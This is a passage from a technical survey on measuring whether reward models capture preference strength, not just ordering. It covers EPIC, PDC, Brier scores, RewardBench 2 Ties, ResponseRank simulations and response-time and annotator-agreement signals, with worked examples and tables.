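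The choice of test steps also matters in practice. In one experiment, a simulated point mass had to move around a wall to a goal. The researchers built a reward called Mirage, which matched the true reward except near one spot far from the goal, where it gave a higher reward than at the goal. Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on steps from a random policy and 0.00005 on steps from an expert policy. A reward learned from preferences had distances of 0.069 and 0.100, so Mirage appeared closer to the true reward in both tests. But policies trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.6 for the learned reward. On a mixture of random and expert steps, the distances were 0.397 for Mirage and 0.057 for the learned reward, which correctly showed Mirage to be worse. PDC depends on its test pairs in the same way.

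EPIC becomes simple for language models if one treats a whole answer as a single action that ends the episode and sets γ to 0. The adjustment then subtracts from each score the average score of answers to the same prompt, and shaping adds the same constant to every score for a prompt. EPIC therefore ignores the same changes that Whitfill and Slocum's uniqueness result permits.

The same paper also tests episode return correlation, which applies the Pearson distance to the total rewards of complete runs. It needs no adjustment for shaping if all runs start in the same state. If the starting state varies, shaping can make the distance almost any value. In a task where a point mass moves along a line, two equivalent rewards had an episode-return distance of 0.56, while their EPIC distance was correctly almost 0.

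When each episode is a single answer, the starting state is the prompt, and episode return correlation is the ordinary correlation between the reward model's scores and the answers' true values. Suppose two answers to a poetry prompt are worth 0 and 1, two answers to a coding prompt are worth 100 and 101, and a reward model scores them 1, 0, 101 and 100. The model ranks both pairs in the wrong order, but its scores have a correlation of 0.9998 with the true values. Subtracting each prompt's average from both the scores and the true values changes the correlation to −1. Anyone who correlates scores across prompts should subtract these averages first.

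EPIC also obeys the triangle inequality, which helps when the true reward is hard to consult. If a stand-in reward is within 0.1 of the true reward, a learned reward's distance from the true reward is at most 0.1 more than its distance from the stand-in. PDC also has this property when converted with the same square-root formula. Establishing the 0.1 bound is difficult, however, because it still requires some access to the true reward.

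Two later measures build on EPIC. DARD uses a model of how the environment behaves, so the adjustment doesn't rely on steps that could never happen. STARC is a family of distances that also has a guarantee in the other direction. If the distance is large, there are two policies for which the wrong reward would favor the one that is much worse under the true reward.

### Squared errors and forecasts

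Another approach is to average the squared differences between the model's gaps and the true ones. This works only if both use the same unit. The Brier score avoids the need for true utilities by comparing the model's forecasts with people's choices. If the model gives a probability p that a person will choose a, the score for that comparison is (1 − p)² if the person does and p² if not, so lower is better. When people actually choose a with probability P, the expected score is

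(p − P)² + P(1 − P).

The second term comes from the choosers' inconsistency, and no model can reduce it. The first term is lowest when the forecast matches the true choice probability, so the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, like cross-entropy. The values in the next table are averages over the six pairs, assuming that people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with the true utilities.

| Scores used | Squared error of gaps | Error left after best rescaling | Brier score |
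|---|---|---|---|
| True utilities | 0 | 0% | 0.083 |
| Model A | 41.8 | 0% | 0.092 |
| Model B | 24.5 | 23% | 0.098 |
| Model C | 167.3 | 100% | 0.751 |
| Model D | 1.3 | 3% | 0.126 |
| Model E | 32.7 | 63% | 0.112 |

Model A has a larger plain squared error than B and E, although its only fault is its unit. Multiplying each model's gaps by the positive number that fits best before computing the error corrects for this. The third column shows the remaining error as a share of the sum of the squared true gaps. For a model with a positive score correlation r, this share is 1 − r², so the corrected error gives the same information as the score correlation.

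The Brier score measures error in probability. It rates model D below B and E because D assigns 27% to a choice that people make 73% of the time. Model B assigns 73% where the true figure is 99.97%. That error is smaller in probability but much larger in utility, because it implies a gap of 1 instead of 8. A developer who cares about gambles or trade-offs would prefer D.

Several recent papers evaluate reward models by the probabilities they forecast. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports Brier scores and a ten-bin calibration error. Its data always list the preferred item second, so its plots of forecasts against outcomes cover only half of the probability range.

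*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) applies the idea to sets of four answers. It uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. For scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the first answer has an 81% chance of being the best. Among published reward models, the best-calibrated ones also tended to be accurate, but ranking the models by calibration and by accuracy didn't give exactly the same order. Some correlation is expected, because putting answers in the wrong order hurts both measures.

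*WildReward* (2026) deals with the problem of units by converting score margins into probabilities. It treats the margin between two answers as the model's confidence and applies the formula σ(a × margin + b), where σ is the logistic function. It fits a and b to half of the test data, a method called Platt scaling, and reports a calibration error of 2.76% on the other half. Doubling all scores doesn't change the result because the fitted a halves. For model A, a = 0.5 and b = 0 would reproduce the true probabilities exactly.

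Whitfill and Slocum object that people can be as consistent about trivial improvements as about important ones. A well-calibrated reward model can therefore still misjudge preference strength, and refitting its scale doesn't fix this.

### Right answers that should tie

A benchmark can test the size of preferences without true utilities if its designers know that certain answers are equally good. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a category called Ties, with 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow." Each has several right answers and many wrong ones. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer, such as red, over another, such as green.

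The Ties score is a weighted combination of two tests. Measuring the margin between right and wrong answers from the lowest-scored right answer to the highest-scored wrong one, the tests are

min û(right) > max û(wrong)

and

min û(right) − max û(wrong) > max û(right) − min û(right).

A model that scores red at 5, green at 4.6 and brown at 3.5 passes both tests, since the margin of 1.1 between green and brown exceeds the spread of 0.4 between red and green. A model that scores them 9, 5 and 4 passes only the first test. Both models rank the answers identically, so they have the same accuracy. Shifting and rescaling the scores doesn't affect either test, because the second test compares gaps measured in the same unit.

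Malik and colleagues argue that RLHF should push a model toward correct answers more strongly than it reduces variety among them. Differences in reward among correct answers matter because the trained policy's probabilities depend exponentially on reward. For example, if "red" and "green" are equally good answers but the reward model scores "red" 4 points higher, training with β = 1 multiplies the odds of "red" over "green" by about 55.

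The test checks only whether one gap is larger than another, so the required margin is the same however wrong an answer is. It doesn't compare gaps on different prompts. A coarse rating scale can also make the test easier to pass. When Malik and colleagues asked language models to rate answers from 1 to 10, the ratings were often the same, and a judge that gives every right answer the same rating passes the second test whenever it passes the first.

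The results show that Ties measures something different from the rest of the benchmark, which measures accuracy. The reward model with the highest overall score, 84.1, scored 81.2 on Ties, while a language-model judge with an overall score of 80.5 scored 90.6. Training data also affected Ties scores. Reward models based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4 when trained on one preference dataset, 56.0 when trained on another, and 87.6 when trained on both. Because the Ties score combines two tests, we can't tell from these figures how much of the gain came from better margins and how much from better ordering.

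*Auto-Rubric* (2025) has the same ambiguity. Giving the language model Qwen3-32B written criteria raised its Ties result from 56.86% to 82.35%, the largest gain in any category, while its overall result rose by 6.72 points. The two Ties percentages correspond to exactly 58 and 84 of the 102 prompts, which suggests that they are the share of prompts passed instead of the weighted score. If so, the gain may reflect order alone.

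### The measures compared

The table shows what each measure requires and how it responds to each fault. "Rescaling" means any positive affine transformation of the scores.

| Measure | Needs true utilities? | Unchanged by rescaling? | Unaffected by ordering errors? | Detects distorted sizes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal accuracy | No, choices are enough | Yes | No | No |
| PDC | Yes, or a stand-in | Yes | Only if the absolute gaps stay the same | Yes |
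| Correlation of scores | Yes, or a stand-in | Yes | No | Yes, but with more credit for order than PDC |
| Correlation of winner-minus-loser gaps with strength | No, a strength signal is enough | Yes | No | Yes, but it also rises if accuracy is higher for strong preferences |
| Spearman or Kendall, on scores | Only their order | Yes | No | No |
| Spearman or Kendall, on absolute gaps | Only the order of the gaps | Yes | Only if the absolute gaps stay in the same order | Only if the order of the gaps changes |
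| EPIC | Yes, or a stand-in | Yes | No | Yes |
| Episode return correlation | Yes, or a stand-in | Yes | No | Yes, but offsets between starting states can hide it |
| Squared error of gaps | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Calibration error | No, if it uses bins | No, unless one refits the scale | No | Weakly for large gaps |
| Brier score | No, choices are enough | No | No | Weakly for large gaps |
| RewardBench 2 Ties | No, but it needs equally good answers | Yes | No | Only if the spread among right answers exceeds the margin over wrong ones |

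## Experiments where the true utilities are known

Computing PDC exactly requires a true utility for every test item, which real annotators can't supply. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues that if pairwise comparisons are the only access to rewards, there may be no meaningful true reward beyond the order of the answers. A simulation avoids both problems because the researcher picks the utility function. The researcher then generates artificial choices from it, trains a reward model on those choices, and compares the learned gaps with the original ones.

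Kaufmann and colleagues use simulations of this kind to test ResponseRank, their method for training a reward model on choices and a signal of preference strength. They also run ordinary Bradley–Terry training on the same data, so the results give evidence about what a reward model can learn from choices alone.

### ResponseRank step by step

People tend to answer faster when their preference is strong. But a careful annotator may need longer for an easy comparison than a hasty one needs for a hard one, so times from different people are difficult to compare. ResponseRank therefore uses only the order of the times within a stratum:

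1. Group the comparisons into strata, for example by annotator.
2. Write each comparison with the chosen item first, and sort the comparisons in each stratum from the fastest to the slowest.
3. Add an artificial last entry, the anchor, whose score is always 0.
4. Train the reward model so that its gaps, winner minus loser, make this ranking as probable as possible under the Plackett–Luce model.

Kaufmann and colleagues illustrate this with a stratum of four comparisons. The last column gives gaps that a trained model might assign.

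| Choice | Winner, loser | Response time | Model's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ over b₁ | a₁, b₁ | 1.2 s | 1.7 |
| a₂ over b₂ | a₂, b₂ | 1.7 s | 1.0 |
| b₃ over a₃ | b₃, a₃ | 1.7 s | 0.9 |
| b₄ over a₄ | b₄, a₄ | 2.3 s | 0.5 |
| Anchor | | | 0 |

The Plackett–Luce model builds the ranking from the top. The exponentials of the five scores are 5.47, 2.72, 2.46, 1.65 and 1, which add up to 13.30, so the first comparison takes first place with a probability of 5.47/13.30, or 41%. The second then has a 35% chance of coming first among the remaining four. The next two steps have probabilities of 48% and 62%, and multiplying all four gives the full ranking a probability of 4.3%. If all gaps were zero, the same ranking would have a probability of 1/120, or 0.8%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the full ranking's probability.

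The anchor accounts for the direction of each preference. If the model scored a₄ above b₄ by 0.5, the gap in the fourth row would be −0.5, and the chance of that comparison ranking above the anchor would fall from 62% to 38%. The anchor also fixes the zero point. Without it, adding a constant to all four gaps would not change the ranking's probability.

Two comparisons in the example tie at 1.7 seconds. The full method would avoid ranking one above the other by splitting the stratum into two shorter rankings, with one of the tied comparisons in each.

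In a stratum with a single comparison, the only ranking is that comparison followed by the anchor. The Bradley–Terry formula gives its probability as exp(s)/(exp(s) + 1), where s is the gap. Developers can therefore mix comparisons with and without a strength signal. In larger strata, each comparison must still rank above the anchor, and each pair of comparisons adds a constraint on which gap is larger. Four comparisons give 4 anchor constraints and 6 pairwise constraints, while ten give 10 and 45, so a misleading strength signal can be very harmful.

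### The simulated annotators

Each artificial item has 20 features, drawn at random between 0 and 1. A neural network with random weights and two hidden layers of 64 units computes the true utility from the features. The reward model is a smaller network with one hidden layer of 64 units. It is trained for 200 steps on 50 comparisons and tested on 200. Kaufmann and colleagues repeat this 100 times for each condition, with new data each time.

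They generate the choices and response times in three ways:

- **Deterministic.** The annotator always chooses the better item, and the response time is exactly 10/(1 + gap). A gap of 0 takes 10 units of time, a gap of 1 takes 5 and a gap of 4 takes 2.
- **Stochastic.** Choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the gap divided by 0.2, so a gap of 0.2 gives the better item a 73% chance. The response time varies at random around the same curve.
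- **Drift-diffusion.** Choice and time come from one process, which psychologists use to model quick decisions. Evidence starts at zero and changes in small steps. Each step combines a steady drift, equal to the utility difference, with random noise. When the evidence reaches an upper or lower threshold, the annotator chooses the corresponding item, and the time taken so far, plus a constant for taking in the options, is the response time.

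The last two settings produce errors in about 8% of choices. The drift-diffusion times are the noisiest guide to the true gaps.

Each comparison also belongs to one of five strata, which stand for annotators of different speeds. All times in a stratum share a random multiplier, the absolute value of a draw from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 3. The slowest stratum is typically around ten times slower than the fastest.

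### PDC and accuracy

The experiment compares ResponseRank with Bradley–Terry training, which ignores response times, and with a regression that uses the deterministic formula to convert each response time back into a utility gap. The other three learners are controls. One is ResponseRank without strata, and the other two shuffle the response times across the dataset but keep the choices. The table gives the average PDC and accuracy with all 50 training comparisons.

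| Learner | Deterministic | Stochastic | Drift-diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.53, 77.7% | 0.53, 76.9% | 0.50, 76.3% |
| ResponseRank | 0.67, 82.1% | 0.68, 80.8% | 0.56, 77.7% |
| ResponseRank without strata | 0.42, 73.3% | 0.38, 71.0% | 0.33, 69.9% |
| ResponseRank, shuffled times | 0.27, 69.0% | 0.26, 67.3% | 0.23, 67.2% |
| Regression | 0.23, 64.2% | 0.24, 64.8% | 0.37, 71.4% |
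| Regression, shuffled times | 0.12, 56.5% | 0.13, 57.9% | 0.25, 67.1% |

ResponseRank scores highest on both PDC and accuracy in all three settings, though its lead is small with drift-diffusion times. The 95% confidence intervals are at most ±0.04 for PDC and ±2.2 points for accuracy. ResponseRank needs an estimated 61 to 83% of the comparisons to match Bradley–Terry training on the full set.

Strata are essential in these experiments. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the version without strata as slightly better than the baseline, but their tables show it is clearly worse than Bradley–Terry on both measures. In the deterministic and stochastic settings, regression does even worse because it converts times to gaps without adjusting for differences in speed. A gap of 1 takes 5 units of time at normal speed. In a stratum that is twice as slow, it takes 10 units, which regression converts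 to a gap of 0. In one that is twice as fast, it takes 2.5 units, which regression converts to a gap of 3.

Without the speed differences, the ranking of the methods changes:

| Learner | Deterministic | Stochastic | Drift-diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.52, 77.2% | 0.50, 76.0% | 0.50, 75.8% |
| ResponseRank | 0.66, 81.5% | 0.66, 80.7% | 0.56, 78.0% |
| ResponseRank without strata | 0.65, 81.2% | 0.64, 80.6% | 0.50, 76.0% |
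| Regression | 0.70, 83.2% | 0.69, 81.8% | 0.50, 76.3% |

Regression now does best in the first two settings, where it assumes the same formula that generated the times. With drift-diffusion times the formula is wrong, and regression does about as well as Bradley–Terry training. Exact times are thus more useful than their order alone if the researcher knows how they relate to preference strength. ResponseRank has only part of this advantage, but its performance hardly changes when the speed differences appear.

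### Where Bradley–Terry's size information comes from

Bradley–Terry training reaches a PDC of about 0.5 without any strength signal. Kaufmann and colleagues partly attribute this implicit learning of preference sizes to the link between choice probabilities and utility gaps. But PDC is just as high in the deterministic setting, where the better item always wins and choice probabilities don't depend on the size of the utility gap.

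There, the information must come from the structure of the items. Suppose utility is a weighted sum of two features. If someone always chooses one unit of the first feature over 1.9 units of the second, but 2.1 units of the second over one unit of the first, they must weight the first about twice as heavily as the second. That ratio fixes the relative size of every gap in utility. The utilities in the simulation are more complicated, but the reward model also has to fit all the choices with one fairly smooth function of the features, which limits the gaps it can assign.

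PDC can also exceed 0.5 with this kind of training. In the deterministic setting, it rose from 0.34 with 25 comparisons to 0.53 with 50.

### Comparing learners of equal accuracy

In both tables, learners with a higher PDC nearly always have higher accuracy too. To test whether response times help a reward model learn the size of preferences in particular, one can compare learners that order the items equally well. Kaufmann and colleagues also report results for smaller training sets, which makes this comparison possible.

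| Setting | Bradley–Terry, all 50 comparisons | ResponseRank, fewer comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0.53, 77.7% | 0.54, 77.5% (with 30) |
| Stochastic | 0.53, 76.9% | 0.54, 76.8% (with 30) |
| Drift-diffusion | 0.50, 76.3% | 0.52, 76.1% (with 40) |

At equal accuracy, the difference in PDC is 0.01 or 0.02, which is within the margin of error. ResponseRank learns more from each comparison, but it improves about as much at predicting the order of preferences as at predicting their size.

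A simple calculation, which the paper doesn't make, points the same way. Suppose the true and predicted gaps, with their signs, follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. Then

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

and

PDC = (√(1 − ρ²) + ρ · arcsin(ρ) − 1) / (π/2 − 1).

In the deterministic setting, Bradley–Terry's accuracy of 77.7% implies a ρ of 0.76 and a PDC of 0.54, and its measured PDC is 0.53. ResponseRank's accuracy of 82.1% implies a PDC of 0.68, and its measured PDC is 0.67. The paper has 36 such results at full data, from six learners in three settings, with and without speed differences. The implied and measured PDCs differ by less than 0.05 in 32 of them.

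The other four are regression results with speed differences, where the measured PDC is 0.06 to 0.08 higher than the implied value. Their accuracy varied most between trials and must sometimes have fallen below 50%. PDC does not depend on direction, so a partly reversed model can still have a positive PDC.

These learners behave as if they had estimated the true utilities with random error, which distorts both the order and the size of preferences. None of them resembles models B and E from the running example, which order every item correctly but badly distort the gaps between them. So the experiments confirm that PDC responds to better training, but they don't include a case in which it reveals a fault that accuracy misses.

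Shuffling the response times removes all their information about the size of preferences, yet ResponseRank still has a PDC of about 0.25. Kaufmann and colleagues interpret this as robustness to noise. But shuffling leaves the choices intact, and the model still orders 67 to 69% of the test pairs correctly. By the formula above, that accuracy alone implies a PDC of 0.24 to 0.29. A PDC of 0.25 in this experiment is therefore what one would expect from a mediocre ordering, and using 0 as the baseline overstates what the model has learned about size.

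A sharper test would use skewed utilities and compare each model's PDC with the PDC of its own ranks. Other simulations already have the true scores needed to calculate PDC. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) uses 16 artificial items as both prompts and answers and scores each pairing with a random neural network. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) follows a similar design. Both papers report accuracy over all pairs.

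### Assumptions built into the simulation

The researchers programmed the simulated annotators to be slower when two items are close. The results show what ResponseRank can do with such a signal, but not whether real response times contain one. Real times also depend on text length, fatigue and distractions. An annotator who overlooks a wrong dose in a medical answer may choose quickly and wrongly, and the method would record a strong preference for the worse answer.

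ResponseRank also receives exactly the right strata, because speed differs only between the five groups and the method is given each comparison's group. With real data, a developer has to guess which factors affect the signal, and a person's pace may change within a session.

The simulation also leaves out two problems found in preference data for language models. All five strata share one utility function, so annotators differ in speed but not in taste. Any two items can be compared, so there are no separate prompts with arbitrary offsets between their scores, which makes it reasonable to compute PDC over random pairs here.

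### Response times and very strong preferences

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use the drift-diffusion process for training as well as for simulation. In their version, evidence starts at 0 and a choice occurs when it reaches 1 or −1. For a utility difference r, the chance of choosing the better item is 1/(1 + exp(−2r)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a different unit, and the average time is tanh(r)/r. If Y is 1 for one choice and −1 for the other, and T is the response time, these formulas combine to

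r = average of Y / average of T.

For a gap of 3, Y averages 0.995 and T averages 0.332, and their ratio is 3. The last two columns of the next table use the paper's variance formulas to estimate how many repeated judgements of a single pair would determine r with a standard error of 0.1.

| Gap r | Chance of choosing the better item | Average time | Judgements, choices only | Judgements, choices and times |
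|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 240 | 130 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 1,400 | 210 |
| 3 | 99.75% | 0.33 | 10,000 | 300 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.20 | 550,000 | 500 |

As the gap grows from 3 to 5, the choice probability barely changes, but the average response time falls by 40%. Response times are therefore most useful where choice frequencies are least informative. These figures assume that the process describes people exactly and that the thresholds are known.

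In RLHF data, each pair usually appears once, so there is no average time to divide by. Sawarni and colleagues train a second model to predict it. To limit the harm from errors in that prediction, they minimise the average of

(Y − (T − t) · r₀ − r · t)²,

where t is the predicted time, r₀ is a rough first estimate of the gap, for example from Bradley–Terry training, and r is the new estimate. Suppose r₀ is 2, the predicted time is 0.48 and the annotator chooses the better item after only 0.28. The first two terms then give 1 + 0.2 × 2, or 1.4, instead of 1, so the fast answer pulls the new estimate up. Sawarni and colleagues prove that small errors in t and r₀ have no first-order effect on the result. They report that this loss beats both choice-only training and a simpler use of times, for linear rewards as well as for small neural networks.

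In Kaufmann and colleagues' experiments with drift-diffusion response times, regression based on the wrong formula was no better than ignoring the times, even when all annotators had the same speed. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) offers a method that also works with other models of how people decide, but the researcher still has to choose which model to use.

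### Average preferences of different annotators

In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) simulate annotators who differ in taste and try to recover their average utility difference, which choices alone can misrepresent. In the earlier example of annotators with gaps of 3 and 0, pooling their choices gave a gap of 1.0 instead of the true average of 1.5, and more data would not correct this error.

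Response times can reveal the average utility gap, because annotators with strong preferences tend to answer sooner. The proposed estimator multiplies each choice, coded as 1 or −1, by a weight that depends on its response time, and averages the results. With thresholds at 1 and −1, a choice made after 0.2 units of time gets a weight of 4.0. The weight falls to 1.0 after 0.5 units, 0.16 after 1 unit and 0.004 after 2. Echenique and colleagues prove that this average equals the true average gap in expectation, whatever the mix of tastes, and that no other smooth weighting has this property. The estimator works even if every annotator is anonymous and makes only one choice.

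The weights depend on where the thresholds lie, which nobody observes in practice, so the paper estimates their positions from the fastest responses. In its simulations, the estimator using these estimates does as well as one given the true thresholds, while the error of the choice-only method levels off however much data it gets.

The proof assumes that all annotators share the same thresholds, meaning they are equally cautious. A hasty annotator with low thresholds would answer quickly even without a strong preference, so their answers would get too much weight. ResponseRank's simulation makes the opposite assumption, that annotators differ in speed but share the same tastes. Real annotators differ in both, so a fast answer from an unknown person could come from a strong preference or a habit of answering fast.

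## Checks against human signals of preference strength

Researchers who work with real annotators can't observe true utilities, so they have to compare a reward model's gaps with signals they can observe. They have tried four: how long an annotator took to choose, how much several annotators agreed, how strong annotators said their preference was, and how much they would pay for the better answer. None of these is in units of utility. At best, a stronger preference goes with a faster choice, more agreement or a higher payment, and often only within a stratum.

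### Ranking comparisons by strength

A test that respects these limits uses only the order of the signal within each stratum:

1. Take comparisons that the reward model didn't train on, and group them into strata.
2. Sort the comparisons in each stratum from strongest to weakest according to the signal.
3. Compute the reward model's absolute gap, |û(a) − û(b)|, for each comparison.
4. Compute Kendall's coefficient between the two orders in each stratum, leaving out ties, and average the results over the strata.
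5. Shuffle the signal within each stratum, repeat the calculation many times, and see how often shuffled signals do as well as the real one.

Suppose an annotator takes 1.2, 1.7, 2.0 and 2.3 seconds to make four comparisons, and the model's gaps for them are 1.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.5. If faster choices reflect stronger preferences, the gaps should shrink as the times increase. Five of the six pairs of comparisons follow this order and one, with gaps of 0.9 and 1.0, does not, so Kendall's coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

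A single stratum of four comparisons is weak evidence. Four of the 24 possible orders give a coefficient of 0.67 or more, so a shuffled signal reaches that level 17% of the time. Over 100 such strata, the average for shuffled signals has a standard deviation of about 0.05, so an average of 0.15 for the real signal would be hard to attribute to chance.

The strata matter because annotators differ in speed. Suppose a fast annotator takes 1 and 2 seconds on comparisons with gaps of 1.0 and 0.2, and a slow one takes 5 and 9 seconds on comparisons with gaps of 3.0 and 2.0. Each annotator's times agree perfectly with the gaps, because the shorter time goes with the larger gap. But if we pool the four comparisons, only two of the six pairs are in the right order, and the coefficient drops to −0.33.

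The check uses absolute gaps, so a model's score doesn't rise just because it picks the right answer more often when the preference is strong. Since most comparisons in preference data concern different prompts, a model that has learned only order should score about 0. However, the check ignores proportions, so a model could double its largest gap without changing the result.

A noisy signal limits the result even for a perfect model. If the signal's errors have nothing to do with the model's gaps, and the relationships are roughly linear, then

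correlation of gap and signal ≈ PDC × correlation of true strength and signal,

with PDC computed over the tested comparisons. A model with a PDC of 0.5 and a signal that correlates at 0.6 with true strength give 0.3, while a perfect model would get 0.6. A researcher who finds 0.3 can't tell from that number alone whether the model or the signal is at fault.

ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, trains on rankings of this kind. They also compute Kendall's coefficient, but between simulated response times and true preference strengths, which tests the signal rather than a reward model. The coefficient is 1 when times follow the formula exactly and everyone is equally fast, and it falls when speeds differ or times are noisy. They cite earlier research that used the basic idea of the check and found that response times correlated with utility gaps a model had learned from choices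 alone. Two papers discussed below compare reward gaps with agreement and with payments.

### Response time

The MultiPref dataset has 10,461 comparisons with four annotations each, and it records how long annotators spent on each comparison. To test whether these times reflect preference strength, Kaufmann and colleagues correlate them with consensus among the annotators, their proxy for true strength. A negative correlation means that annotators tend to choose faster when there is more consensus.

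| Variables | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Time and consensus, all comparisons | −0.05 |
| Time and consensus, within annotators | −0.08 |
| Time and consensus, within annotators and eight groups of text length | −0.05 |
| Time and text length, within annotators | +0.47 |
| Text length and consensus, within annotators | −0.07 |

If consensus were the same as preference strength, the gaps of a perfect reward model would correlate with speed at only 0.08. Distinguishing that correlation from zero by two standard errors would take about 600 comparisons, or about 2,500 for a model with a PDC of 0.5. Consensus is a rough measure, so response time may follow true strength somewhat better. For example, if consensus correlated with true strength at 0.5, the correlation between response time and true strength would be −0.16, which is still weak.

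The times recorded in MultiPref mostly reflect things other than preference strength. They include the time annotators spend reading the answers, which increases with length, and the time they spend rating the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, marking the strength of the preference and giving reasons. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that times may be more useful where annotators only make a quick choice. Even then, caution and fatigue affect the times, and people can take a long time to decide between two options that they value highly for different reasons.

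Text length deserves particular care because it is related to consensus as well as to time. The usual formula for a partial correlation predicts what should remain of the link between time and consensus once length is held constant:

(−0.08 + 0.47 × 0.07) / √((1 − 0.47²)(1 − 0.07²)) ≈ −0.05.

This matches the value the researchers found within groups of similar length. So part of an already weak signal arises because long answers take longer to read and produce slightly less consensus. If a reward model gave smaller gaps to long answers, its gaps would correlate with response time even if it had learned nothing else about preference strength.

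Grouping by length as well as by annotator removes this shortcut, but it leaves more comparisons without a partner in their stratum, and the rank check can't use those. In MultiPref, 2% of comparisons have no partner when the strata are based on annotator alone. Adding eight length groups raises this to 14%, and using 32 instead raises it to 42%.

### Agreement between annotators

Kaufmann and colleagues compute agreement from all four annotations of a comparison, each of which is a clear preference, a slight preference or a tie:

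agreement = (1.0 × (c⁺ − c⁻) + 0.5 × (s⁺ − s⁻)) / N.

Here c⁺ and s⁺ are the numbers of clear and slight preferences for the chosen answer, c⁻ and s⁻ are the same counts for the rejected answer, and N is the number of annotations, including ties. If two annotators clearly prefer the chosen answer, one slightly prefers it and one slightly prefers the rejected answer, agreement is (2 + 0.5 × 0)/4, or 0.5.

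As printed, the formula gives a negative number when the choice used for training went against the majority. But the researchers describe agreement as independent of that choice, which amounts to taking the absolute value. The absolute value also fits the rank check, which uses an absolute gap. The weight of 0.5 for slight preferences is arbitrary, but changing it to 0.25 or 0.75 made little difference to the researchers' reward models.

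The same agreement value can describe quite different opinions. Four slight preferences for one answer give 0.5, and so do two clear preferences for it and two ties. If two annotators clearly prefer a and two clearly prefer b, agreement is 0, the same as for four ties. For that split, 0 is a reasonable target if the reward model should learn the average preference, but it is a misleading measure of how much individual people care.

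Four annotations per pair also give only a rough measure of preference strength. Suppose people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, and we count only which answer each of them picks. If the true gap between the answers is 1, four annotators are unanimous 29% of the time, and if it is 3, they are unanimous 82% of the time. When we compare one pair with each gap, the votes are more lopsided for the larger gap in 62% of cases and for the smaller gap in 6%, and they tie in the rest. A perfect reward model would therefore get an average coefficient of about 0.83, rather than 1, on the cases without a tie. The vote split is still far more informative than response time in MultiPref.

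*Diverging Preferences* (2024) judges reward gaps by how much annotators agree. A reward model should score the preferred answer much higher when annotators largely agree, and score the answers equally or almost equally when their preferences diverge. Otherwise, a language model trained on these rewards will learn to serve a single point of view. The paper attributes many disagreements to differences between users' perspectives rather than noise. It concludes that reward models "make Decisive Decisions over Divisive Preferences", meaning that they strongly favor one answer even when annotators are divided.

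Agreement among annotators is roughly a choice frequency estimated from a few votes, so it is a fair test of whether a reward model has learned how often people choose each answer. But using it to measure preference strength assumes that frequent choices reflect strong preferences, which critics of Bradley–Terry dispute.

### Stated strength

Annotators can also say how strong their preference is. This takes extra effort, and one annotator's "slight" preference may be another's "clear" one, so it makes sense to compare labels only within each annotator. With two labels, the rank check reduces to measuring how often a clear preference has a larger reward gap than a slight one by the same annotator, across all such pairs. If this happens 70% of the time, the coefficient is 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4.

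*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) uses a finer scale. Annotators say whether one answer is slightly better, better or much better than the other, and the researchers code this as 1, 2 or 3, with a plus or minus sign to show which answer is preferred. Three to five people judge most comparisons. Annotators cannot choose a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences.

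The annotators often disagreed about direction and strength. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.489 for the raw labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers then kept the three most similar labels for each comparison and removed comparisons where even those were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping comparisons with an average near zero raised it to 0.878. Some of this increase is automatic, since the procedure discards labels that disagree. The discarded comparisons would be valuable for testing reward models because their reward gaps should be small.

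The same annotators had rated the helpfulness of each answer on a five-point scale. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 between the stated preference and the difference between the two ratings. Both measures are human judgements, so this correlation doesn't test a reward model's gaps. It is also calculated with signed values, so agreement on which answer is better raises it even if the sizes don't match. If the two measures always favoured the same answer but their sizes were unrelated, with sizes of 1 to 3 equally common on one and 1 to 4 equally common on the other, the correlation would still be 0.85.

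The strength of a stated preference matches the difference between the two answers' ratings to some degree. The ratings differ by 3 or 4 for 93.4% of the strongest preferences, and by 1 for 58% of slight preferences. Annotators also consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the comparisons where both had the same helpfulness rating, so asking for a preference directly captures differences that separate ratings miss. These results suggest that people can describe the strength of a preference fairly consistently within one sitting.

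Wang and colleagues use the labels to train reward models in two ways. If m is the stated strength and the gap is the winner's score minus the loser's, the losses are

margin loss = −log σ(gap − m)

and

scaled loss = −m · log σ(gap),

where σ is the logistic function. At a gap of 2, the ordinary loss is 0.13. For a preference of strength 3, the margin loss is 1.31, which pushes the gap well beyond 3, while the scaled loss is 0.38, as if the comparison appeared three times in the data. The margin loss treats the labels as distances on the model's own scale, although nothing guarantees that "much better" means three times as much as "slightly better".

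The researchers evaluate these models on RewardBench, which measures how accurately a reward model orders answers. Models trained from the same language model score 91.5 with either the ordinary or the margin loss, and 92.7 with the scaled loss. The ordinary loss also gives a score of 92.7 when training starts from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings. These results show that stated strengths can help a model order answers, but not whether the gaps between its scores follow those strengths. One could check this on the dataset's 352 validation comparisons.

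### Training on the signals in MultiPref

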